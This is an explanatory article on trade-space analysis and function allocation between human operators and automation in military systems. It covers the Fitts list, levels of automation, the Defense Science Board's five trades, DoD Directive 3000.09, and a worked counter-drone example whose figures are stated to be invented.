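# Trade-space analysis for dividing decisions between human operators and automated systems in military operations

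## What is a trade space, and what is being divided between people and machines?

Trade-space analysis is a method for comparing ways of dividing work before choosing one. In military use, the work is usually a mission's decisions, divided between human operators and automated systems. The analyst sets out the possible divisions, scores each on performance, risk and the burden it puts on people, and examines what switching from one to another would gain and lose. The ideas behind the method come largely from American research, much of it civilian work on air traffic control, undersea robots and nuclear power stations.

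Take one decision in air defence. A radar has picked up an aircraft that does not answer identification signals, and the crew's system must label the track (the moving plot that the radar builds from successive echoes) as hostile or not. The decision could be divided in at least five ways:

- The operator studies the track's speed, height and course and decides without help.
- The computer points out suspicious features, and the operator decides.
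- The computer proposes a label, which takes effect only after the operator agrees. This is human approval.
- The computer's label takes effect after a few seconds unless the operator stops it. This is human veto.
- The computer decides alone.

Choosing among these options is called function allocation, which means assigning each task or decision in a system to a person, a machine or both. The five options above cover a single function, but an air defence mission also involves detecting the aircraft, choosing a weapon, firing it and checking the result. An allocation assigns all of a mission's functions. The trade space is the set of possible allocations together with their scores on every criterion that matters.

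Two of the usual criteria concern the operator's state of mind. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention, perception, thought and action. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator can have a low workload and still have poor situation awareness, for example after watching a computer label tracks for an hour.

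Suppose an analyst had scored the five options as follows. The figures are invented.

| Allocation | Tracks correctly identified | Seconds to decide | Workload (0–100, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 90% | 40 | 80 |
| Computer advice | 93% | 35 | 70 |
| Human approval | 94% | 25 | 55 |
| Human veto | 92% | 12 | 40 |
| Computer alone | 88% | 2 | 10 |

Human approval beats both the unaided operator and computer advice in every column, so those two options are dominated. In general, if *s*ᵢ(A) is the score of allocation A on criterion *i*, arranged so that higher is better, then A dominates B when *s*ᵢ(A) ≥ *s*ᵢ(B) for every *i* and *s*ᵢ(A) > *s*ᵢ(B) for at least one. The options that are not dominated form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here it contains three allocations, and switching from one to another to improve one criterion makes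 at least one other criterion worse.

The frontier depends on which criteria the analyst includes, so an option can look useless just because the analyst didn't measure what it does well. For example, if the table had a column for situation awareness, and the unaided operator scored 85 while no other option scored more than 70, the unaided operator would be back on the frontier.

### Matching the job to the better performer

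An older, simpler method was to list what people and machines each do better. In 1951, ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, advised American authorities on which parts of the work in a planned air traffic control system to leave to people. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six advantages of people over the machines of the day and five of machines over people. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part years later, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines responded faster and applied force more smoothly, did not tire of routine, could hold information briefly and then erase it completely, were better at deductive reasoning (including computation),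 and could do many things at once.

This became known as the Fitts list, and the obvious way to use it is to give each function to whichever party does it better. For the hostile track, that advice conflicts, because recognising an odd pattern and judging what it means are on the human side of the list, while speed and handling forty tracks at once are on the machine side. The list gives no way to weigh these strengths against each other.

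Fitts and colleagues were more careful about their list than many of the people who used it. They conceded that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion and that they could not foresee what machines might one day do. They also recognized that safety and efficiency had to be balanced against money, and guessed that any fixed budget probably had one best combination of people and equipment. They doubted that people could monitor automatic equipment and take over when it failed, since long idle stretches make people inattentive and a controller who has not followed the traffic cannot step in intelligently. They preferred to have machines monitor people. Their doubt weakens the case for assigning functions straight from the list, because giving a function to a machine usually creates a new job of watching the machine.

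The list is also "obviously out of date", according to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories it assigns to people. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (2025), a review of 123 sources published since 1983, notes that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Few of those sources cite the list by name, but nearly all that discuss keeping people involved follow its reasoning, giving the machine the routine work and the person the final decision. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports another criticism, that the list frames the whole question as one of substitution and so gives engineers a justification, possibly a mistaken one, for replacing people.

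Nuclear engineers drew the same comparison as a chart, which is probably the nearest early relative of a trade space. The chart appeared in a 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) explains its regions. Each function is a point on the chart, with one axis measuring how well a person would perform it and the other how well a machine would. If the machine's expected performance is unacceptably low, the function goes to a person by default, and if the person's is too low, it goes to a machine. If both are too low, designers should rethink the function and keep it only as a last resort.

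In the remaining area, either the person or the machine could do the job. If one would be substantially better, the function goes to that one unless an overriding consideration intervenes. The regions where the person or the machine is substantially better are separated by a band, bounded by lines of constant proportional difference, where the gap is too small to decide the allocation. Cost, the workers' preferences and experience with proven designs are considered only inside this band.

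So the chart has more than one criterion, but performance decides first and the others only break ties. If a machine identified tracks much better than an operator, designers would give it the task even if its errors were of a far worse kind, unless somebody invoked an overriding reason. The 1983 method did have designers test and revise their allocations, using simulation and checking consistency and cost, among other things. Joe and colleagues object that even these tests do not explicitly cover how people work together. Trust and communication within a team can make it perform well below what an analyst predicted from its members' separate abilities.

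### Levels and stages

The list and the chart are mostly about who gets a function. A second line of work asked how much of it each party gets. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles and mechanical arms worked from a distance. Their interest was in supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the detailed control. Between steering every movement by hand and leaving the machine to itself they saw many intermediate arrangements, and they proposed a scale of them. A level of automation is a point on such a scale, running from full human control to full machine control of a function. Here are the ten levels, in the later version that Cummings reproduces, applied to the radar track:

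| Level | What happens to the track |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the possible labels |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one label |
| 5 | The computer applies its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer applies it unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer applies it, then always informs the operator |
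| 8 | The computer applies it and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | The computer applies it and informs the operator only if its own program calls for that |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the operator |

Level 5 requires human approval, and level 6 allows a human veto. According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, the research literature overwhelmingly favours this middle part of the scale. If the operator does nothing, the system takes no action at level 5 but labels the aircraft a hostile track at level 6. In air defence, an operator may do nothing because of distraction, overload or a broken link, so moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the outcome of every such lapse. Moving from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list of options. The levels are ordered, but there is no reason to treat the distances between them as equal.

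The scale countered the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says its originators never meant it to guide design. Cummings credits the scale with giving engineers a vocabulary for competing designs, but it deals mainly with who has final authority and much less with how person and computer might work together. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, later rejected levels of automation as a basis for design.

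Another weakness is that a single number has to describe several different activities. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the radar track, a designer might automate acquisition almost completely, automate most of the analysis, require human approval for the decision, and leave the firing of any missile to the operator. Calling this system "level 5" would hide the differences between stages. With ten levels at each of four stages, one function has 10⁴, or 10,000, possible profiles.

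To choose among them, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed two sets of criteria. The primary ones concern the effect on the human operator:

- mental workload;
- situation awareness;
- complacency, meaning that the operator trusts the automation and stops checking it;
- skill degradation, the loss of abilities that the operator no longer practises.

The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage, checks it against the primary criteria and revises it. The designer then applies the secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and the ease of fitting the automation into the rest of the system.

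A reliability figure from trials holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly outside the conditions it was designed for. Cummings argues that algorithms that search for the best plan are brittle because they can consider only the variables that designers identified in advance as critical. Designers cannot anticipate every effect of weather or enemy movements. An identification system with an excellent record against known aircraft may therefore do badly at the start of a war if the enemy flies a new type.

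Experimental evidence supports keeping the criteria separate. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* found that automating the selection among options in a laboratory control task lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. A designer who had measured performance alone would have seen little reason to automate. Performance was also significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone, so sharing a job is not necessarily a safe compromise.

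### Why compare whole allocations?

With four stages and two sets of criteria, designers had most of what they needed to define a trade space. But they could still apply the stages and criteria to one function at a time, without considering that functions compete for the same person's attention.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with a weapons task. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a set path, watch five lights and four gauges and correct any that strayed, and find and attack ground targets. They always did the first two jobs by hand, but the targeting varied. In one condition the pilot did all of it, in another the computer located and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon, and in the third the computer did everything, including releasing the weapon.

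Pilots strayed furthest from the path when they did the targeting themselves, as one would expect. Hancock had also predicted that pilots would do their other two jobs best under full automation, but that their mental workload would be higher than under partial automation because they would have to check a weapon release they did not control. Pilots instead responded faster to the lights and gauges when they controlled weapon release than when the computer did.

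The study is small, its targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and most of the pilots knew only traditional forms of aircraft automation. In the fully automated condition, they also had the extra task of counting how many targets the computer destroyed correctly, which Hancock added deliberately so that they could not ignore the automation. The size of the effect therefore can't be assumed to hold in a real cockpit. The more important finding is that automating weapon release made the pilots worse at monitoring gauges, a function that nobody had reallocated. A designer who used the Fitts list or the nuclear chart to compare pilot and computer only at weapon release would have had no place to record this effect.

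Trade-space analysis therefore scores the whole allocation (who flies, who watches the gauges, who finds the target and who fires) on several criteria at once. Five functions with five possible divisions each give 5⁵, or 3,125, allocations, so analysts have to discard most of them before any serious scoring. Even after good scoring, someone still has to choose among the allocations on the frontier. In the invented table for the radar track, moving from human approval to human veto cuts 13 seconds and 15 points of workload, but adds two misidentified aircraft in every hundred. A commander who expects cruise missiles might accept that trade, while one whose radar covers a busy airline route probably would not.

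## Why did the Pentagon's advisers prefer trade spaces to levels of autonomy?

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) brought senior Pentagon officials the case for judging a division of work as a whole instead of one function at a time. A task force of twelve, including retired generals, a retired admiral, technologists and academics, reviewed the armed services' plans for drones, ground robots and other uncrewed systems. They urged the department to abandon "levels of autonomy", the military's name for scales based on Sheridan and Verplank's. They proposed a framework that examines who in the chain of command does the work, in which phase of the mission, and with what trade-offs for the rest of the system.

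The services had been arguing about the word "autonomy" for years. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a study for the research organisation MITRE, reviewed more than 100 planning documents and found only 14 that dealt specifically with autonomy. In 2010 the Air Force declined to define the term. A 2011 Pentagon roadmap distinguished automatic systems, which follow a preset plan, from autonomous ones, which direct themselves towards a goal. Working groups meanwhile debated how to divide autonomy into levels.

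### The case against levels

Planners had used the levels as roadmaps, treating each one as a milestone toward a more advanced machine. The Defense Science Board objected that a machine is rarely at one level. In the same minute, a drone may hold its altitude unaided, propose a new route for its pilot to approve, and leave the choice of target entirely to a person. This division of decisions also changes during a flight, so a planner who specifies "level 6" for an aircraft leaves most of it undefined.

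The task force also thought that roadmaps misdirected money. To reach a milestone, a programme builds the computer functions that define the level, whether or not the mission most needs them, and neglects the displays and tools that show operators what the machine is doing. The resulting designs are brittle, and the services add people to cover the gaps, which defeats one of the main reasons for automating. Levels also increased commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. The task force replied that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no machine or soldier is fully autonomous.

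In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues added that the levels do not always form a proper order. They separated self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do without help, from self-directedness, which is what people allow it to do without control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than their cautious engineers permitted, so no single level describes them. The opposite case, a machine with more freedom than competence, is more dangerous. David Woods, who wrote the article with three colleagues, had served on the task force, so it is better read as a fuller statement of the panel's reasoning than as independent support.

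Much of this criticism applies to the misuse of levels, and the task force itself said that the roadmaps misread Sheridan's scale. Parasuraman and colleagues had already answered part of the objection by giving each stage of the work its own level. But even a detailed profile of levels doesn't show the drawbacks of moving up a level, such as how many more people the system will need or what will happen when the enemy does something new. The Board's framework was meant to show them.

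### Echelons and mission phases

In the echelon view, designers list the mental work at each rank and ask whether a person, a computer or both should do it. A pilot or sensor operator steers the vehicle, points its sensors and watches for faults. A section leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander and staff assess the wider situation, choose between plans and prepare for contingencies.

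The Defense Science Board found most of the automation at the bottom of the chain of command. Higher up, staff were still matching dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets largely by hand. Planning software is well suited to this job, but a roadmap for vehicle autonomy would probably leave it out because the work isn't done in a vehicle.

The timeline view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. Most effort so far had gone into routine tasks during implementation, such as following a planned route. The task force saw uses for software before launch (drawing up contingency plans and setting limits on what the machine may do), during the mission (detecting that part of the plan is obsolete) and at the end (landing the aircraft and sorting its data).

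This is more realistic than a fixed allocation, but it gives the analyst much more work. If each of the five functions in the earlier count can be divided differently in each of three phases, the number of possible allocations rises from 3,125 to 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion.

### The five trades

The task force used "trade space" in its own sense, to mean a tension between two things that a designer wants. The framework has five of these, and "trade" is a clearer word for them. The task force compared a system to a balloon. Autonomy expands what the system can do, but neglecting any of the five trades can burst the balloon.

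| Trade | Benefit | Unintended consequence | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness: optimality against resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | Brittleness | Surprising breakdowns; more staff or training than promised; creeping costs of complexity |
| Plans: efficiency against thoroughness | Balanced use of computing power | Sticking to a wrong plan, or struggling to revise it | Missing early signs of trouble; following a plan that no longer fits; improvising a new one that ignores important constraints |
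| Impact: centralised against distributed | Ability to act at the right echelon | High cost of coordination | Underused machines; too much or too little trust in them; unnoticed side effects; micromanagement |
| Perspectives: local against global view | Balance between the area covered and the detail seen | Data overload and slower decisions | People working out slowly what they should see at a glance; difficulty finding the important events |
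| Responsibility: short-term against long-term goals | Trust, because the handling of risk fits the mission's priorities | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination | Avoidable harm from friendly fire; failures put down to human error; units shifting risk or blame to one another |

The most striking evidence concerns fitness. Planners had expected drones to fly 20 orbits (patrols that each keep an area under watch around the clock) for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding targets. Demand then grew to 85 orbits to give integrated sensor coverage of whole areas, which was more than the system was designed for. The Defense Science Board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. At that rate, 85 orbits would take 14,450 people. The Air Force called staffing its uncrewed aircraft its most critical personnel problem.

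This history fits what Bradshaw and colleagues cite as the "law of stretched systems", the general rule that people use any improvement to work at a higher intensity and tempo, so the system ends up at full stretch again. An analyst who assumes that commanders will demand no more work than before will probably overestimate how many staff a new machine will save.

The 170 people are weaker evidence of brittleness, because a large crew might instead result from too little automation. About a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones were processing sensor data and turning it into useful information. The task force also acknowledged that the aircraft began as remotely operated prototypes, whose designers gave little thought to which mental tasks a computer could take over. The report does not compare them with a differently designed aircraft, which would separate the two explanations.

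The task force gave no figures for plans, but it described a mechanism. An efficient planning program saves computing power by relying on assumptions about the situation, and those assumptions can stop it from detecting a change. Suppose a supply robot's planner assumes that a bridge is open and never rechecks. The robot will take the shortest route every day, but if someone destroys the bridge, it will still drive to the river. The task force wanted planners that could work from the commander's intent and use more computing power or switch algorithms when a plan ran into problems.

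The choice between centralised and distributed control depends heavily on the mission. On a stealth mission, for instance, the vehicle may make more of the decisions on board. Distributing decisions among many vehicles adds the task of coordinating them, and an operator may lose track of what they are all doing. The warning signs for this trade include both over-trust and unjustified mistrust, so a designer must find out which is present before deciding whether to tighten or loosen control.

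In the perspectives trade space, a close view of one place obscures the wider scene, and a wide view obscures the detail. The extra data from the Predator drone required 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of what the aircraft collected reached the soldier on foot. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Board put the current need at 19 analysts per orbit and expected up to 2,000 once new sensors could watch a broad area at once. For 85 orbits, that would raise the total from 1,615 analysts to as many as 170,000, more than any air force could hire. The 5% figure is harder to interpret, because hours of video of an empty road are no use to a patrol and the figure does not show how much of the other 95% soldiers needed.

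The report appears to swap the definitions of two trades in the short list that introduces them. The list describes "impact" as seeing both distant and local information, and "perspectives" as concentrating action in one unit or spreading it across several. The report's table and longer discussion have these the other way round, as does the briefing by the task force's chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, which suggests that the list is wrong.

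Responsibility concerns which goals people hand over to the machine. If it looks after short-term goals, such as staying in the air, the crew can concentrate on the purpose of the mission. The Defense Science Board task force was not asking for less automation. It estimated that automating the Predator's take-off and landing could save 30% of the aircraft's operating costs, and listed both among proven capabilities that the Pentagon underused.

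The warning signs for this trade are more serious. They include avoidable harm from friendly fire. The task force cited the deaths caused by the Patriot air defence system as a case of automation creating new ways to fail. A verdict of "human error" is also a warning sign, presumably because it can hide a bad division of work. Murphy and Shields mention gaps between responsibility and authority. Such a gap exists when an operator is held responsible for an action that the machine controls.

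### A checklist without measures

The task force probably took the five trades from theory and added the drone examples afterwards. In 2011, while Woods was serving on the task force, he and Hoffman published *Beyond Simon's Slice*, an article on five fundamental trade-offs in systems where people and intelligent machines depend on each other almost continuously.

The framework is useful as a checklist because it covers questions that the table of scores leaves out. In the earlier choice between human approval and human veto for labelling a radar track, the fitness trade would lead a designer to ask how the computer labels an aircraft type it has not encountered before, and the responsibility trade would lead them to ask who is accountable for a label that took effect because an operator was looking elsewhere.

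But the framework gives no way to turn the answers into scores. It has no units for resilience or coordination, no method for generating the options, and no rule for choosing between a design that is better on fitness and one that is better on perspectives. The Defense Science Board called it a "candidate" framework and a point of departure, and said that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness. Murphy and Shields likewise called for new methods of quantifying design trades, resilience and the cost of coordination.

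The task force hoped that the warning signs would let designers trace a symptom back to its source, but the same symptom can appear in several trade spaces. Needing more people than planned, for example, can be a sign of trouble with fitness, with impact (people to coordinate) or with perspectives (people to analyse data). A programme manager who sees the headcount rising probably already knows that something is out of balance, but still has to find out what.

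### What the department did with it

The Board recommended that officials use the framework when approving new programmes, but the department adopted the Board's research priorities more visibly than its method of judging designs. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), which sets out the plans of the group coordinating the department's autonomy research, lists the framework's three views as background and includes a single line on human-machine trade spaces. It divides the research by technology: machine perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of machines, and testing. The budget for the year was $149 million. Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist, wrote in a 2016 briefing, *Autonomous Horizons*, that these areas grew out of the task force's research recommendations.

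Zacharias reproduced the task force's chart of functions by echelon but still proposed "autonomy levels" that could shift during a mission as needed. Letting the level change addresses the objection that no machine stays at one level from take-off to landing, but it doesn't show the drawbacks of each level. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the Navy, also wrote of giving uncrewed systems "higher levels of autonomy".

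The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which was mainly concerned with trust and with adopting the technology faster than adversaries. The study's first recommendation was that the Pentagon's acquisition chief require a set of practices for all software-dominated systems, including a framework for assigning functions and tasks across teams of people and machines. The task force had drafted such a framework four years earlier, but the Board evidently did not regard the matter as settled. The 2016 panel also noted that users often want the division of work to stay fluid, but that a system able to run either fully under human control or fully on its own would be an extreme and costly design.

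Weapons policy took a different course. In November 2012, four months after the task force's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. As the Defense Science Board summarised it in 2016, the directive distinguishes:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human operator selects and authorises specific targets;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons, which allow a person to intervene and stop an engagement;
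- autonomous weapons, which, once active, can select and engage targets without human intervention.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the three categories. They are in effect levels of autonomy, and the middle one is close to a human veto. Much of the 2012 criticism doesn't apply to them, because they describe authority over a single function, selecting and engaging targets, and not a whole vehicle. Officials need categories of this kind to decide which weapons require a stricter review before development, but the categories are little help to an engineer deciding how many people should crew a weapon and what the computer should do for them.

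## How is a trade-space analysis carried out?

In American procurement, the office buying a system usually commissions the analysis, and the contractor's human factors engineers or a government laboratory do the work. They should do it early, while the size of the crew is still undecided, because once the builder has settled how many seats an aircraft will have, many of the allocations worth comparing are no longer possible. One opportunity is the analysis of alternatives, in which the Pentagon compares ways of meeting a military need, such as a new aircraft or an upgrade of the old one, before it commits to a programme. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, likewise advise designers to allocate functions before they create technologies and interfaces.

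The armed services specify human engineering work mainly through a standard called *MIL-STD-46855*. Under *MIL-STD-46855A*, which the Department of Defense (2011) issued to replace a handbook, contractors must ensure a proper allocation of functions and check that the tasks left to operators, maintainers and support staff are within human capabilities. The standard calls for these analyses as early as possible and allows updates at any point in the acquisition. Contractors have some latitude in how they work, so they could probably comply without comparing two complete allocations.

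The Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering* gives reviewers of space programmes a more specific checklist. A contractor that plans to automate tasks must describe how it chose them and show how the automation affects human error, mission performance and crew size. These effects would be reasonable criteria for a trade space, but a contractor can report on all of them without comparing alternative designs.

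### From a mission to a list of options

Suppose an air base wants a system that finds small hostile drones and jams them. The analysts break the mission into 12 functions, such as building tracks, identifying drones and aiming the jammer, and consider three possible holders for each: the operator, the shift commander and the computer. With *k* possible holders for each of *n* functions, there are *k*ⁿ allocations, in this case 3¹² or 531,441. If one simulator run takes half an hour, running each allocation once would take about 30 years nonstop. Counting shared arrangements, such as human approval, as extra holders would add even more allocations.

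The total depends on how finely the analysts divide the work. Smaller pieces give more options, but also more handovers between person and machine. In *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation*, the Beijing researchers Huang, She and colleagues (2024) say it is very tricky to decide when to stop splitting. One of their solutions is to split the work into the smallest identifiable operations, then join those that always follow one another in a fixed order or would be too burdensome to hand over.

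The analysts then discard options that break a constraint. Huang and colleagues start with the limits of human and machine capability, then consider policy, cost, and whether an option fits the organisation's tactics, procedures, regulations and culture. At the air base, only the computer is fast enough to build tracks and aim the jammer. Under the policy, only the commander can set the rules for jamming and close the runway. That leaves eight functions and 3⁸ or 6,561 allocations. If six of those eight form three pairs that are not worth separating, five units remain, with 3⁵ or 243 allocations, which the simulator could run in about 122 hours.

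This pruning removes options before anyone has scored them, and some constraints are firmer than others. Nobody can build radar tracks by hand for 40 drones at once, but a constraint attributed to "culture" may only reflect the fact that the base has always had a crew of four. It helps to record the reason for each exclusion and rerun the analysis without the policy constraints, so that the people who set the policy can see what they give up by keeping it.

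Huang and colleagues also propose a second round of screening during the mission, using rules based on the operator's state, equipment failures, the time available and the surroundings. In one example rule, a person's suitability for a task falls to 40 when time is marginal and to 0 when it is inadequate. They acknowledge that nobody has really put such dynamic allocation into practice in complex safety-critical systems.

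### Measures and where the scores come from

Huang and colleagues separate outcome criteria from process criteria. Outcome criteria include the risk of an accident, success in reaching the goal, and the time and resources used. Process criteria include workload, situation awareness, team coordination, and the reliability of people and machines.

Workload and detection rate overlap as measures. Overload matters largely because overloaded operators miss things, and a detection rate from a trial with overloaded operators already includes some of that harm. Giving workload its own column then counts that part twice. Workload is still worth including because a one-hour trial won't show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift.

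Expert judgement is usually the cheapest source of scores, and early in a programme it may be the only one. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, for about 90 minutes each, so a system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would need at least nine interviews. For *Human-centered command and control*, Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in uncrewed systems in four groups, using each group's results to prepare the next interviews. They used the answers to model current and future tasks, who should do them, and what information people and machines would need to exchange. Interviewing in sequence lets later experts correct earlier ones, but it also means that the four groups' answers are not independent. Experts on today's drones also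 have no experience with automation that doesn't exist yet.

If the analyst can describe the work in enough detail, a computer model can compare hundreds of allocations before anyone builds a prototype. Trials with real operators are more convincing, but they come late and cover few options. In 2021, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote that the human-machine teams the Pentagon was developing had never gone through test and evaluation, and offered testers a framework for sorting the possible measures. A sensible analysis probably uses experts to narrow the options, a model to compare the rest, and trials to test the last few.

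### A worked example

Suppose the analysts at the air base have narrowed the choice to five ways of deciding which drones to jam. The figures in the table are invented. The detection rate is the share of hostile drones that the system correctly identifies. A serious error is jamming a friendly aircraft, and the table shows the chance of this for each friendly aircraft that appears. Peak workload is scored from 0 to 100.

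| Allocation | Detection rate | Chance of serious error | Peak workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.80 | 0.010 | 85 |
| Machine filters, person decides | 0.88 | 0.012 | 90 |
| Human approval | 0.90 | 0.008 | 70 |
| Human veto | 0.93 | 0.015 | 45 |
| Automatic | 0.92 | 0.030 | 20 |

As with the radar track, human approval dominates the first two options. Of the three options left on the frontier, human veto has the best detection rate, human approval has the lowest risk of error, and the automatic system has the lowest workload.

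To choose among them with weights, the analysts need a common scale. A usual method is to give the worst remaining option on each measure 0 and the best 1, and to place the others in proportion:

*u* = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

For the workload of human veto, this gives (45 − 70) / (20 − 70) = 0.5.

| Allocation | Detection | Error | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 0 | 1 | 0 |
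| Human veto | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Automatic | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The analysts multiply each rescaled score by the weight of its measure and add up the results. The weights sum to 1. Three sets of weights produce three different winners:

| Weights (detection / error / workload) | Human approval | Human veto | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | **0.73** | 0.56 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.17 |
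| 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.10 | 0.57 | **0.87** |

Finding the weights at which the best option changes is more informative. If the other two measures split the remaining weight equally, approval overtakes veto when error has about 70% of the weight, and the automatic system overtakes veto when workload has just over 50%. A commander who is unsure whether error deserves 30% or 50% doesn't need to decide, because veto scores best either way.

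Equal weights are not neutral, because after rescaling each weight applies to the full range between the worst and best options, which is 0.03 for detection and 0.022 for error. Equal weights therefore imply that detecting 30 more of every 1,000 hostile drones makes up for jamming 22 more of every 1,000 friendly aircraft. Few commanders would accept that exchange if asked about it directly. Asking them about such exchanges is a better way to set weights than asking which measure is more important.

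Rescaling can also let discarded options affect the result. If the analysts had rescaled all five options together, the worst detection rate would have been 0.80 instead of 0.90, and the worst workload 90 instead of 70. Approval would then have overtaken veto at an error weight of about 48% instead of 70%. So with 60% of the weight on error, the choice between approval and veto depends on whether the two discarded options were included in the rescaling. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at values that mean something to the commander.

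Ranking options by a weighted sum can also exclude a good compromise. Take three options with rescaled scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two measures. None dominates another, but with weights that sum to 1, the compromise always scores 0.4 and at least one of the extremes scores 0.5 or more. Because no choice of weights ranks the compromise first, analysts should show decision-makers the whole frontier as well as the top-scoring option.

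With hard limits, by contrast, a good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad score on another. Suppose the base sets a maximum of 0.010 for the chance of serious error and 60 for peak workload. Human approval meets the error limit but exceeds the workload limit by 10 points. Human veto keeps workload within the limit, but its chance of serious error is 50% too high. The automatic system's chance of serious error is three times the limit. The manual option only just meets the error limit and has a workload of 85, and filtering exceeds both limits.

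No option is left, so the base has to either redesign the system or relax a limit. Better displays or a second operator might cut the workload of approval by 10 points. The designers might also have the computer handle the clear cases under human veto and send only the doubtful ones for approval, which would be a new allocation with its own scores. If the base relaxes a limit instead, raising the workload limit to 70 would admit approval, and raising the error limit to 0.015 would admit veto. Either change might be reasonable, but someone with the authority to make it would have to do so openly, whereas choosing by the equally weighted sum would have led to veto without that decision.

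Limits suit measures where results get sharply worse past a certain point. Cutting workload from 90 to 70 may decide whether the operator copes, while cutting it from 45 to 20 may do little good, but rescaling treats every point as equally important. However, a limit of 60 treats a score of 60 as fine and 61 as unacceptable. Analysts should therefore check how moving each limit slightly changes the results. They should also agree the limits before anyone sees the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find a limit that suits a favourite design.

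Analysts also need to test whether uncertainty in the scores could change the decision. The manual option is dominated partly because approval has a lower risk of error, 0.008 against 0.010. In a trial with 1,000 friendly aircraft for each option, analysts would expect 8 errors with approval and 10 with the manual option. Chance could easily reverse that difference. If the true figure for approval were 0.011, the manual option would return to the frontier, but it would still break the workload limit, so the decision here wouldn't change.

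### Functions that cannot be separated

Roth, Sushereba and Militello treat scoring and comparing options as only part of deciding how to allocate work. In 2019 they reviewed allocation methods with highly autonomous systems such as drones in mind. Most of the projects they found had used a single method. They recommended combining four activities: analysing the demands of the work, exploring different ways of distributing it, examining how people and machines will depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and exploring the trade space of options. Ernst, Militello and Roth describe a related method with six activities for Army helicopters.

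*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) goes further and, in its account of the review, describes function allocation as fundamentally about exploring a trade space. The four activities suggest a more modest role for that exploration, because a table of scores is only as good as the options in it, and the first three activities determine those options. The field has not settled on one procedure. Begum and Aqlan (2025) surveyed 149 papers in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, analysed 17 of them closely, and found the literature fragmented.

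The third activity, on how people and machines depend on each other, raises the most serious difficulty for the procedure so far. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that designers cannot assign functions independently of one another, because how well one party does its part depends on what the others are doing and on what each can see of the others' work. For example, assigning "identify the drone" to the computer does not specify who helps it or how.

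Their alternative is interdependence analysis. The analysts list the subtasks and the capacities each one requires, such as sensing, knowledge or judgment. For each capacity, they rate whether each possible performer can do it alone and reliably, can do it alone but not fully reliably, can do it only with help, or cannot do it. They then rate the help other team members could give, which might be essential or might only make the work more reliable or efficient. Where the designers decide to support a form of help, they specify what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do.

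At the air base, only the computer can search the whole sky, but it sometimes mistakes a large bird for a drone. An operator can recognise the bird on camera. The analysts would rate the computer as able but not fully reliable, and the operator as able to make it more reliable. For the operator to help, the system must show which identifications are doubtful, give some warning before the next one needs attention, and let the operator order a second look. If the analysts simply assigned identification to the computer, the need for these features might go unnoticed.

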